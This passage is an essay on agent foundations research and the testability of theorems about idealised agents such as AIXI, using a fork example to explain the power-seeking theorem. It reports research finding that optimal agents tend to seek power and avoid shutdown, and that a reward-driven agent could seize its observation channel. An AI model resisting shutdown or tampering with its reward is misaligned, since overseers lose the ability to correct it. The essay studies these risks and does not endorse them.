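# Testability and scientific productivity of mathematical research on idealised agents

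## What research on idealised agents is and what it produces

An idealised agent is a mathematically defined decision-maker that lacks some of the limits of real ones. It may have unlimited time to compute, perfect memory, or preferences that never conflict. Economists and philosophers have reasoned about such agents since at least the 1940s. More recently, a small number of AI safety researchers have studied them in a field called agent foundations. These researchers look for exact definitions and theorems about agency, reasoning and goals, in the hope of making advanced AI safe. They mostly write proofs and run few or no experiments, so it is unclear what could show one of their theories to be wrong, or how an outsider could tell whether a line of work is productive.

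### Three idealised agents

The expected-utility maximiser is the oldest and simplest of the standard examples. It has a list of possible acts, a probability P(s) for each state the world might be in, and a utility u(a, s), which is a number for how good the result of act a would be in state s. For each act it computes

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

and it takes the act with the highest total. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3. Carrying an umbrella is worth 8 in any weather, and leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Leaving it scores 7, so the maximiser carries the umbrella. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One of the axioms, for instance, requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.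 Researchers call this kind of consistency coherence.

The maximiser needs probabilities from somewhere. Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal source for them in 1964. Take a universal Turing machine U, a theoretical computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits, as if from coin flips. The chance that its output begins with a given string x is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

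where the sum runs over programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short explanations of the data count for more than long ones. Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol by comparing the weights of the programs that have matched the data so far. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe it as a kind of ideal learning algorithm, and there is an exact guarantee behind the description. Treat every program as a rival forecaster, and penalise each forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Solomonoff's predictor then falls behind any given rival by at most a fixed amount, which depends only on the rival's starting weight. For a program 1,000 bits long the amount is about 1,000 bits, however long the data run on. No computer can carry out the method exactly,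 because no procedure can tell in general which programs will eventually print the required string and which will run forever.

Marcus Hutter combined prediction and choice in 2000. The resulting agent, AIXI, picks its action at step k by the rule

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

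It is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's weighting, applied here to programs q that turn a sequence of actions into a sequence of observations o and rewards r. The bracket adds up the rewards from the present step to the final step m. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment may send back, assuming the agent chooses as well as it can at every later step. The agent needs no separate rule for exploration, because an action that yields useful information already raises the expected later reward.

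Hutter called AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm" in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, using Solomonoff's weights. Another agent may do better in any particular environment. Demski and Garrabrant call this optimality result fairly trivial, because it comes close to restating AIXI's definition.

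### What the three leave out

The definitions of all three agents ignore the time and memory that computation takes. The maximiser sums over every state, and the other two weigh every possible program. Some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing time, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily.

Agent foundations researchers worry more about the assumption that the agent is separate from its world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it acts on, where other things can copy it, rewrite it or switch it off. AIXI cannot represent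 this situation, because all its hypotheses are computable environments and AIXI is not computable, so none of them contains it.

These models also leave no room for uncertainty about one's own reasoning. Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that anyone who holds a belief also knows everything that follows from it. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of a box with a complicated Rube Goldberg machine inside. A ball goes into the box and comes out of one of two chutes. A logically omniscient reasoner who knows how the machine works also knows which chute the ball will use, but a real reasoner with the full blueprint may have to guess because tracing the mechanism takes too long.

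### How the gaps became a field

Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, starts from these omissions. Solomonoff's setting specifies exactly which worlds are possible, how plausible each is before any evidence, and how to score the predictor. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that all three become open questions again when the predictor is part of the world. They also raised a problem more closely tied to safety. AIXI's reward arrives through its observations, so an agent could score well by seizing control of its observation channel while neglecting whatever its designers wanted done in the world. Around 2017, MIRI's work on these problems was called highly reliable agent design (HRAD).

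Researchers on logical uncertainty ask how to assign sensible probabilities to claims that an agent could in principle prove or refute but has not had time to. Those working on decision theory ask what the phrase "what would happen if I acted otherwise" means for an agent whose action is itself a fact about the world, particularly when other agents are copies of it or can predict it. Others ask how an agent can justifiably trust a smarter successor whose actions it cannot predict. The broadest question, embedded agency, is what a theory would look like for agents that have no clean input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and change themselves, and are made of the same material as everything around them. Demski and Garrabrant treat most of the other questions as parts of this one.

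Few people research idealised agents. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that three full-time researchers work on the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's attempt at a mathematical theory covering both humans and AI systems. It gave a range of one to ten for tiling agents, the study of agents that modify themselves while keeping their goals, and the same range for natural abstractions, a theory of concepts that John Wentworth and David Lorell are developing. It estimated that more than 500 people work on adjusting the behaviour of existing models. These figures are rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry. The work has also spread beyond MIRI, which has since changed its strategy. Abram Demski announced a departure from the institute in August 2024, Alex Altair recruits for a fellowship called Dovetail, and Cole Wyeth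 at the University of Waterloo and Hutter at Google DeepMind continue the work on AIXI. The *Agent Foundations* page of LessWrong, an online forum where many of these researchers publish, lists announcements of two conferences at Carnegie Mellon University, for 2025 and 2026.

### Kinds of result

Some of this research produces definitions. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected total reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the top score by construction. Such a definition cannot be false, though it can be useless or fail to capture what people mean by "intelligence".

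Existence theorems establish that something with the desired properties is possible. If two agents each try to predict the other by simulating it, neither simulation ever finishes. In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a solution, the reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. It answers at random wherever a definite answer would lead to contradiction. With such an oracle, agents can reason about one another as ordinary parts of the world. Demski and Garrabrant note that these agents still need unlimited computing power. However, Wyeth and Hutter point to a later proof that successive approximations can reach one such oracle in the limit, so a version of AIXI built on it has a better claim to being approximable than anyone has shown for the original.

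Impossibility theorems show that an idealised agent cannot have certain properties together. For example, no computable assignment of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, a fact closely tied to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A formal account of reasoning about mathematics therefore cannot be both computable and fully consistent. Logical induction, a method from 2016, is computable but not fully consistent.

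Much of the criticism in this research takes the form of counterexamples. Demski and Garrabrant present one in which an agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. If there were a proof of "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0", the agent would find it and take the 5, so the first half of the statement would be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic a conditional whose "if" part is false always counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore guarantee its truth. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, whenever one can prove this about a statement, one can prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and an agent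 that searches for long enough takes the $5. The agent's design looked reasonable, and more thinking time does not fix the problem.

Hutter suggested in 2012 that AIXI was probably optimal in stronger senses than anyone had yet proved. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter constructed a counterexample using a "dogmatic prior", which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes in its account of AIXI. An agent with this prior starts out nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. It has no incentive to test this belief, so it may never learn to act well.

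Researchers also produce informal clarifications. *Embedded Agency* is an informal survey of obstacles, and its main contribution is identifying where existing theories fail. MIRI uses the term "deconfusion" for replacing a vague concept with one precise enough to reason with, and its researchers count this as a result in its own right.

A single paper often mixes these kinds. The most direct way to embed AIXI is to let it predict its own actions with the same universal distribution it uses for its observations. Wyeth and Hutter noticed that people usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. They defined that agent and tried it on the simplest environment they could think of, which returns each action as the next percept. They proved that its predictions never converge on the right answer for some sequences of actions. This failure depends on an adversary choosing the actions, and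 they do not know whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence by itself. They also proved that a standard correction to the distribution lets the agent learn any deterministic environment.

### Three uses of one theory

The same mathematics can have different uses, and an objection that defeats one may not apply to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that classical economists often took expected utility as a description of how people do decide, while philosophers study it as a standard for how people should. An experiment in which shoppers choose inconsistently counts against the description but not the standard, since people can fail to meet a standard. Critics of the standard instead point to cases where a reasonable person could depart from it. The encyclopedia's companion article on rival theories (2022) lists four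 sources of such cases: infinite or unbounded value, goods that one cannot compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

A theory can also guide design. Soares and Fallenstein use the example of chess, where Claude Shannon described ideal play in 1950 as a search through the tree of all moves and replies. Nobody can build the full tree, but programmers needed the idea of it before they could justify any practical shortcut. If builders do no better with a theory than without it, that counts against it as a guide to design.

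Genewein and colleagues use AIXI in all three ways. They suggest that the training of a large language model can be described as a bounded approximation to Solomonoff's ideal. They use AIXI as a standard, the upper limit against which to measure any machine intelligence. They also draw from it a recipe for building agents, which is to add explicit planning to a strong predictor, but they concede that theory of this kind has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

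Predicting agents also demands more from a theory than designing them does. Rice and Manheim (2022) draw this distinction in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*. Building an agent safely requires a theory that fits at least one advanced system, which the builder may choose, while prediction requires a theory that fits whatever system somebody builds, including a neural network that nobody understands. They found no MIRI researcher who had defended HRAD as a way to predict such systems, though some critics seemed to assume that this was the argument for it. Wentworth, who works outside MIRI, does defend it on that ground.

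Defenders of research on idealised agents broadly hold that people are still deeply confused about what agents, goals and good reasoning are, that aligning a very capable system is close to hopeless while the confusion lasts, and that simplified models are the way to clear it up. Among the critics whom Rice and Manheim cite, Christiano suspects that good reasoning is messy in its details, and Rohin Shah expects the theories to stay too imprecise to build on. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, observed that Solomonoff induction and AIXI are closely related to this work and do not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. Demski and Garrabrant reply to such objections that the aim is to understand something that will also matter in systems people can run, not to run the model itself. They add that an idealisation can be too unlike its subject to serve even that purpose,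 and the two sides disagree about how often that happens.

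## What it means to test a theorem about an ideal agent

Experiments can settle part of the dispute over how often idealisations mislead. They test the bridging assumption, not the theorems themselves. This assumption is that some real system meets a theorem's conditions closely enough for the theorem's conclusion to hold of that system too.

### A fork with one exit on the left and three on the right

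Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell each suggested that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals. Other researchers suspected that this fear only projects human instincts onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) studies the question mathematically, using a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The model has a finite set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A policy picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as any policy can. The paper proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and to avoid shutdown.

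A smaller example shows the reasoning. An agent stands at a fork. The left branch ends in a single final state, and the right branch leads to a junction from which the agent can go on to any one of three final states. Once in a final state it stays there forever and collects that state's reward at every step, so its long-run average reward depends only on where it ends up. Suppose the four rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Call the left one r₀ and the others r₁, r₂ and r₃. Going right is optimal when the best of the three beats r₀, and

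$$P(\max(r_1,r_2,r_3) > r_0) = 1 - P(r_0 \text{ is the largest}) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

The four rewards all come from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero and each reward is equally likely to be the largest, whatever the distribution's shape.

The result does not require random draws. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and the largest number is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues use this kind of argument. They call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit, and by "most reward functions" they mean at least half of every orbit. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the guarantee from a half to three-quarters for the toy environment in the original paper. With n final states on the right, the fraction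 is n/(n + 1), so it grows with n. In the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to one final state and surviving leads to thousands of others, the follow-up suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die at once.

### Why no observation can refute the theorem

The result has the form "if A, then C", where A is the list of conditions on the fork, the rewards and the agent, and C is the conclusion that the agent goes right with probability 3/4. Only a case in which A holds and C fails could contradict it, and the proof shows that there are none. If somebody finds agents that go right half the time, either A does not hold for them or the observer has miscounted. The proof could contain a mistake, but people can find it without watching any agent, by checking the steps or calculating a counterexample.

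The philosopher W. V. O. Quine disagreed with this in principle, because he held that experience tests all beliefs together, including those of logic and mathematics. He thought physicists might one day give up a law of logic to make sense of quantum mechanics. But nobody proposes to revise the rules of counting because of how a robot behaves, so in research on idealised agents the theorem is safe from refutation by experiment.

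Karl Popper proposed the best-known test of whether a claim belongs to science. He held that a theory is scientific if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces the idea to a contrast he noticed as a young man. Einstein's theory implied that heavy bodies bend light, which physicists of the time thought very unlikely, and astronomers' observations in 1919 could have contradicted it. Popper could think of no human behaviour that would contradict psychoanalysis, and he considered this a weakness. He also insisted that scientists agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory.

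By this criterion the theorem about the fork is not science. Popper put logic as a whole in the same category, though he accepted that unscientific ideas can be enlightening. The claim "agents trained in this way go right about three-quarters of the time" does qualify, provided that testers say in advance what result will count as a refutation. They need to do this because the claim is about a probability, so any number of right turns is possible by luck. They could, for example, choose fewer than 60 right turns among 100 separately trained agents. If the true figure were 75 per cent, a result that low would occur less than once in a thousand such experiments.

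### From the theorem to a trained system

Several assumptions separate the calculation from that prediction, and observation bears on nearly all of them.

| Assumption | What could overturn it |
|---|---|
| The real choice has the same layout as the model, with one final state on the left, three on the right and no path between the branches | Exploring the environment and finding another route or a missing exit |
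| The agent can tell which state it is in and knows where its actions lead | The agent chooses differently after someone gives it a map |
| Only the final state matters to the agent, not the journey or the delay | Changing the rewards along the way changes its choice |
| The rewards favour no final state over another, and ties are rare | A survey of the reward functions that developers really use |
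| The system pursues the reward that its developers specified | In a new setting it passes up that reward and heads for something else |
| The system finds the best available option | Its score falls short of the calculated optimum |
| The agents in the sample are separate cases | Many of them turn out to share a training run or a reward function |
| The four final states are the right things to count | No observation by itself, because this is a choice of description |

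Whether it is better to move to the position with more options depends on the layout, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. In a small environment, one move leads to a position with more power, which they define roughly as the average reward an agent could achieve from there across many possible goals. That position has power 3/4, and the other position has power 2/3. Yet moving to the other position is optimal with probability 2/3, because for most goals the more powerful position is a detour. The fork avoids this problem because its branches never meet.

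The prediction also fails for an impatient agent. If the agent cares only about the reward at the next step, it compares the first state on the left with the first state on the right. When the rewards of those two states come from the same distribution, the chance of going right falls to one half.

The assumption about rewards is the hardest to defend for systems that people build, since developers do not choose reward functions at random. If every developer rewarded only the left-hand state, every optimal agent would go left, and the theorem would still be true. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that although one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under their conditions, without other information, designers in practice try to specify a good one. They add that it may be hard to find a reward function without the bad incentive. This last point is a claim about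 engineering, which the proof neither supports nor refutes. Similarly, the figure of one in a million for Pac-Man is a proportion of possible reward functions, not of those anybody would use.

Trained systems also don't always find the best option. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with a branch that has three final states, two of which the agent can reach only by choosing one particular action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. A learning agent that starts by acting at random will practically never find them. In the fork, an agent that had found only one of the three exits on the right would be comparing one state on each side, so it would go right half the time. If it had found two, it would go right two-thirds of the time. The theorem describes an agent that finds its options without having to search. Putting back the limits on search changes the answer, which makes this a first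 case of de-idealisation.

The last row of the table is different because it depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the three final states on the right differ only in the colour of a wall, a modeller might reasonably treat them as one, and the answer becomes 1/2. Experiments can show whether a system's reward or behaviour depends on the colour, which gives the modeller a reason to count one state or three. But the world has no built-in division into states, so someone has to choose one before the theorem applies.

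Turner and colleagues wrote that their theorem does not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They acknowledged that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, but still expected their main conclusions to carry over. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), calls optimal policies a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents" and devotes a chapter to the step from optimal to learned policies. Other researchers have since run experiments on power-seeking in trained agents.

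### What a failed prediction shows

Suppose a laboratory trains 100 agents on 100 random sets of rewards and only 50 go right. Luck is a poor explanation, because the expected number is 75 and the standard deviation is about 4. At least one row of the table must be false, but we can't tell which from the count alone.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this predicament early in the twentieth century. A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with other beliefs, such as those about instruments and surroundings. When the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one of the group is wrong, but, in Duhem's words, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers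 kept the theory and gave up the belief that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they again kept the theory and proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and Mercury's orbit was not explained until Einstein's theory of gravity.

A defender of the power-seeking argument could therefore answer the failed experiment by saying that the agents had not trained for long enough. The answer might be right, as with Neptune, or it might be an excuse, as with Vulcan. The philosopher Larry Laudan warned against concluding from such cases that evidence never settles anything. One can always save a hypothesis by blaming something else, but it does not follow that doing so is always reasonable.

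In a laboratory system, the experimenter can often find the faulty assumption, because they wrote the environment and the rewards. In an environment this small, a computer can also work out the optimal choice for every set of rewards, and Turner and colleagues released code for this. If the optimal policy goes right 75 times and the trained agents go right 50 times, the fault lies in what the agents learned, not in the layout or the rewards. The bridging assumption is harder to test on a large language model in public use, which people worry about more, because nobody has an agreed list of states, a known reward function or a calculated optimum, so a failure could have many more causes.

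A successful prediction can mislead as well. Suppose 75 of the 100 agents go right. The theory predicts this for optimal agents, but it would also happen if each agent went to one of the four final states at random. The experimenter can separate these explanations by checking each agent's choice. An optimal agent goes right exactly when the best reward is on the right, so the theory predicts all 100 choices. Agents with random destinations would match only about 62 of those predictions.

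Stephanie Palmer, who studies how nerve cells process information, described a case of this problem in a discussion published by The Transmitter as *Must a theory be falsifiable to contribute to good science?*. Palmer and colleagues had calculated the most information about the future that a group of cells in the retina could carry, and found that real cells came close to that limit. Reviewers were hostile to the paper. Palmer came to think that the team also needed to show that a textbook model of these cells would not do equally well. When the team ran the comparison, the textbook model fell short of the limit, and the result became much easier to publish. Palmer concluded that theories of optimal behaviour are testable, but that data which merely agree with the theory will not persuade people.

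### Testing a standard of rationality

Palmer's group asked whether cells actually behave optimally. A standard of rationality needs a different kind of test, because violations alone do not refute it. A famous exchange illustrates that test.

In May 1952 the statistician Leonard Savage presented a set of axioms for rational choice at a conference in Paris. Anyone who obeys them chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would. Over lunch the economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to make two choices. With the prizes that most later accounts use, they are:

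- **Choice 1.** Take 1 million for certain, or take a gamble with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- **Choice 2.** Take an 11% chance of 1 million, or take a 10% chance of 5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of 5 million in the second, but no utility function allows both. If the utility of nothing is zero and the utilities of 1 million and 5 million are u(1) and u(5), preferring the certain million means that u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5). Subtracting 0.89u(1) from each side leaves 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5). Preferring the chance of 5 million in the second choice means that 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1), which contradicts the first preference.

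Savage gave the inconsistent answers. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct what happened next. Savage imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets that would produce all four options:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, certain million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Choice 1, gamble | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
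| Choice 2, chance of 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| Choice 2, chance of 5 million | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under either option, so they give no reason to prefer one. The two choices are identical on the other eleven tickets, so someone who prefers the safe option in one choice should prefer it in the other. Savage switched to the 11% chance of 1 million and wrote, "I have corrected an error", though he admitted he still felt drawn to his original answer. *The Noble Savage* (The Big Questions, 2010) quotes a passage in which Savage grants that preferences are subjective and so cannot be mistaken in one important sense, but maintains that they can be in a subtler sense.

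Expected utility theory poorly described the choices that Savage and others made here. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported a range of experiments, including choices of this kind, that appeared to invalidate it as a descriptive model. Savage had kept the theory as a standard for rational choice because he tested that standard in a different way. He held that anyone who tentatively accepts a theory of rational choice must study the cases where it seems to go wrong and decide in each, on reflection, whether to keep their first impression or accept what the theory implies.

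Savage's procedure allows a person to reflect on a choice that violates the theory and still side with their first impression, as Allais did. This leaves the theory open to criticism, which it would not be if every violation could be dismissed as a mistake. The economist Itzhak Gilboa has turned this into an observable test, in which researchers explain the theory to people whose choices violate it and see whether they then wish to change those choices. The theory succeeds as a standard for people who do, and fails for those who understand the explanation and still refuse.

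The result of such a test may depend on how someone describes the options. Savage's table makes the shared tickets obvious, while Allais's wording draws attention to the loss of a guaranteed fortune. Dietrich and colleagues accept that Savage's reasoning was coherent and that a person can come to satisfy an axiom in this way, but they deny that it entitles an economist to call other people's choices mistaken. Savage's correction was valid by rules of reasoning he already found compelling, and someone who does not find them compelling has not made the error he corrected.

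The fork involves no standard of this kind. If an agent goes left when the best reward is on the right, that refutes the prediction that it would go right, but not the claim that it would do better there. A researcher who uses an idealised agent as a standard therefore need not worry about that observation, but has to make the assumptions in the first table to use the same agent to forecast what trained systems will do.

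### Ideas that make no predictions until it is too late

Alex Turner, the first author of the power-seeking theorem, later complained in the LessWrong thread *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?* that words such as "pre-paradigmatic" and "deconfusion" help shield much alignment theorising from falsification. In Turner's view, many of the field's central ideas make no testable predictions until an AI takeoff, a period of very rapid growth in AI abilities, has begun. On the pessimistic view, people may not be able to correct their mistakes after that point.

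This complaint is about claims about the world, such as the claim that advanced AI systems will pursue fixed goals and resist correction. An observation could contradict these claims, so they are falsifiable in Popper's sense, but if that observation can come only during a takeoff, nobody can use it in time. The complaint is not that mathematics is untestable. Nobody could reasonably ask for an experiment that might refute the 3/4 result, and Turner has published theorems of the same kind.

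Critics who agree with Turner add that the claims often imply predictions about present systems, and that supporters overlook the predictions that fail. For instance, if it is extremely hard to specify what people want, one would expect it to be hard to get a language model to follow a request as the user meant it. Early chat models were fairly good at this. The critics say this should lower confidence in the original claim, even if it does not refute it.

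Some defenders reply that the claim was always about systems far more capable than today's, and that they too expected present models to look well behaved. One of them compared it to a theory of good moves in Go, which is no worse for being little help with chess. Whether the reply works depends on what each side expected beforehand. If both sides thought today's good behaviour equally likely, observing it favours neither. If one side gave it a 90 per cent chance and the other 30, it favours the first by three to one. Few people wrote down such numbers in advance, so the two sides now disagree about what the older arguments predicted as well as whether they were right.

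## The argument that experiments cannot help yet

Alex Altair, of the research group Dovetail, accepts that agent foundations has few predictions to offer so far and does not think experiments would help at this stage. Altair set out the reasons in August 2025 in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, a post on LessWrong. Altair spends working days reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking and trying to prove theorems. Being asked about planned experiments feels to Altair like being asked why there is no soldered prototype. The argument has five premises:

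1. The phenomenon under study, a powerful artificial agent, does not exist yet.
2. Such an agent would be deadly by default, so nobody should build one in order to learn from it.
3. Present AI models do not display the phenomenon, so they cannot stand in for it.
4. Agency does not depend on what an agent is made of, so researchers can study it without handling any particular physical system.
5. Researchers lack understanding of facts they already have, not new data.

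Altair concludes that the next step in agent foundations is to find the right concepts and prove theorems about them. Altair thinks experiments on existing models are useful for other safety questions, such as how to interpret those models.

The premises support the conclusion in two separate ways, and a critic has to answer both. Premises 1 to 3 imply that researchers have nothing suitable to experiment on, while premises 4 and 5 imply that they would learn little even if they had something suitable.

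### Whether there is anything to experiment on

In the longest reply in the LessWrong thread, an anonymous commenter pointed out that scientists often study things nobody has made yet, such as a room-temperature superconductor. Researchers can also study partial agents now. People are intelligent and pursue goals some of the time, and AI models do so to some degree and are cheap to run experiments on. If a theory of agency applies to neither, the commenter saw little reason to expect it to apply to the first dangerous AI system, which may be no tidier. The commenter quoted Soares, a leading figure in the field, who expects the first artificial minds to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no distinct component that holds their goals.

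A defender could reply that the theory applies only above some level of ability, but would then have to explain where that level lies and why the first dangerous systems will be above it. Altair argued instead that there is nothing to check yet, because the aim is "a theory that can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems" and no such theory exists. Altair had been working on it for a little over three years, thought it might take a few more, and worried constantly in the meantime about whether the assumptions matched reality. Altair used "experiments" to mean things like training neural networks, not every kind of contact with the world.

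This reply contradicts part of premise 3, because if the finished theory will make predictions about current systems, those systems must display enough of the phenomenon to test it. The remaining claim is that current models could test a finished theory but cannot help anyone find it. Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory and asked for some of the predictions. Wyeth offered one about language models and described the evidence for it as loose.

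The agents available for study have changed a great deal since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for public models, on tasks with checkable answers. To finish a task that takes a person more than three working days, a system almost certainly has to keep to a goal through many steps and change its plans when something goes wrong. Premise 3 is therefore much harder to defend than it was in 2025. Premise 2 does not prevent researchers from studying these agents either, because companies have already released them.

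Models' poor results on tasks that require judgement give defenders of premise 1 some support. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Altair could fairly say that the agents that matter are far more capable than these models, and that nobody can study such agents yet. But premise 1 then needs a capability threshold. Without one, its defenders could dismiss every system anyone can study as not powerful enough, and would have to give up the premise only when experiments had become too dangerous to run.

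The time available has also shrunk, on some forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow its development. Previously, even the member of their group who expected it soonest had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. If they are right, a theory that takes "a few more years" from August 2025 may come too late to guide the design of such systems. This does not refute Altair's argument, which is about the next step in the research and not whether the research will finish in time, but it does make leaving existing agents out of the work riskier.

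### Whether more data would help

Better AI agents do not affect premise 5. Altair argues that in ordinary science, people observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it, whereas with AI they already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the workings of the learning algorithms, and want to know what follows from them. They might ask what fraction of AI systems will seek power or resources as a means to other ends. Chemists needed experiments because many laws of matter would fit everyday experience, but Altair thinks that decades of living among people, together with long discussions with other researchers, provide enough information about agents.

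However, knowing the laws is often not enough to work out their consequences. Mateusz Bagiński, a commenter who found much of Altair's case persuasive, suggested that agents may resemble the subjects of complex systems research. Researchers in that field can prove some neat theorems but have to simulate or observe the rest. Theorists can also learn from observations what needs explaining. Biologists noticed that an animal's energy use grows roughly as its body mass to the power of 3/4, so an animal 16 times as heavy uses only about 8 times as much energy. The physicist Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived this rule from the properties of the networks that carry resources through the body.

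The anonymous commenter named one fact that researchers do lack, namely how far and in which respects people and AI models behave like agents. To apply a theorem to a given system, researchers must make the bridging assumption that the system is coherent enough, and they can check that assumption only by examining the system.

Premise 4 leaves a similar gap. An agent's training data and design could matter even if it makes no difference whether the agent runs on silicon or on nerve cells. Natural selection does not depend on what organisms are made of, and biologists still run experiments on it.

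Altair's model for a science without experiments is the theory of computation. Altair suggests that Archimedes could not have worked it out, because nothing in his life would have pointed him to the idea of a computing machine, but that people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, could have done so without knowing anything about transistors. *Bunk in AF*, a post from June 2026, goes further and rejects the common view that agent foundations needs "more empirical grounding". It argues that either a non-empirical theory of agency is possible, in which case it needs no such grounding, or the field does not really exist.

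Even if those are the only two possibilities, researchers do not know which is true. The anonymous commenter thinks computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat definition, and that many other ideas have none. The AI researcher Richard Ngo once made a related point about physics, arguing that people who want to know what makes others happy or start-ups succeed can make progress by experiment while theorists write ever more elegant equations on unjustified assumptions. But Ngo later wrote in the same LessWrong thread that he had changed his mind dramatically, and now thinks researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. Bagiński thinks the form a theory of agents will take is an open question that people cannot answer in advance by reasoning alone.

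### The rocket analogy

Altair's post restates an older defence of this research. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, published a dialogue called *The Rocket Alignment Problem* on the institute's website. It is set in a world where people build aircraft but have not discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute and worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not get there. Alfonso, a sceptic, would rather put fins on the craft, keep the Moon in view and steer.

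Beth's institute is trying to work out how fast an ideal cannon would have to fire an ideal cannonball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but thinks that anyone who could aim a rocket at the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so she finds it alarming that nobody can solve it.

In the real world the solution takes one line. A ball moving in a circle of radius R at speed v accelerates towards the centre at v²/R. Near the ground gravity supplies an acceleration g of 9.8 metres per second squared, and the Earth's radius is about 6,370 kilometres, so the ball stays up if

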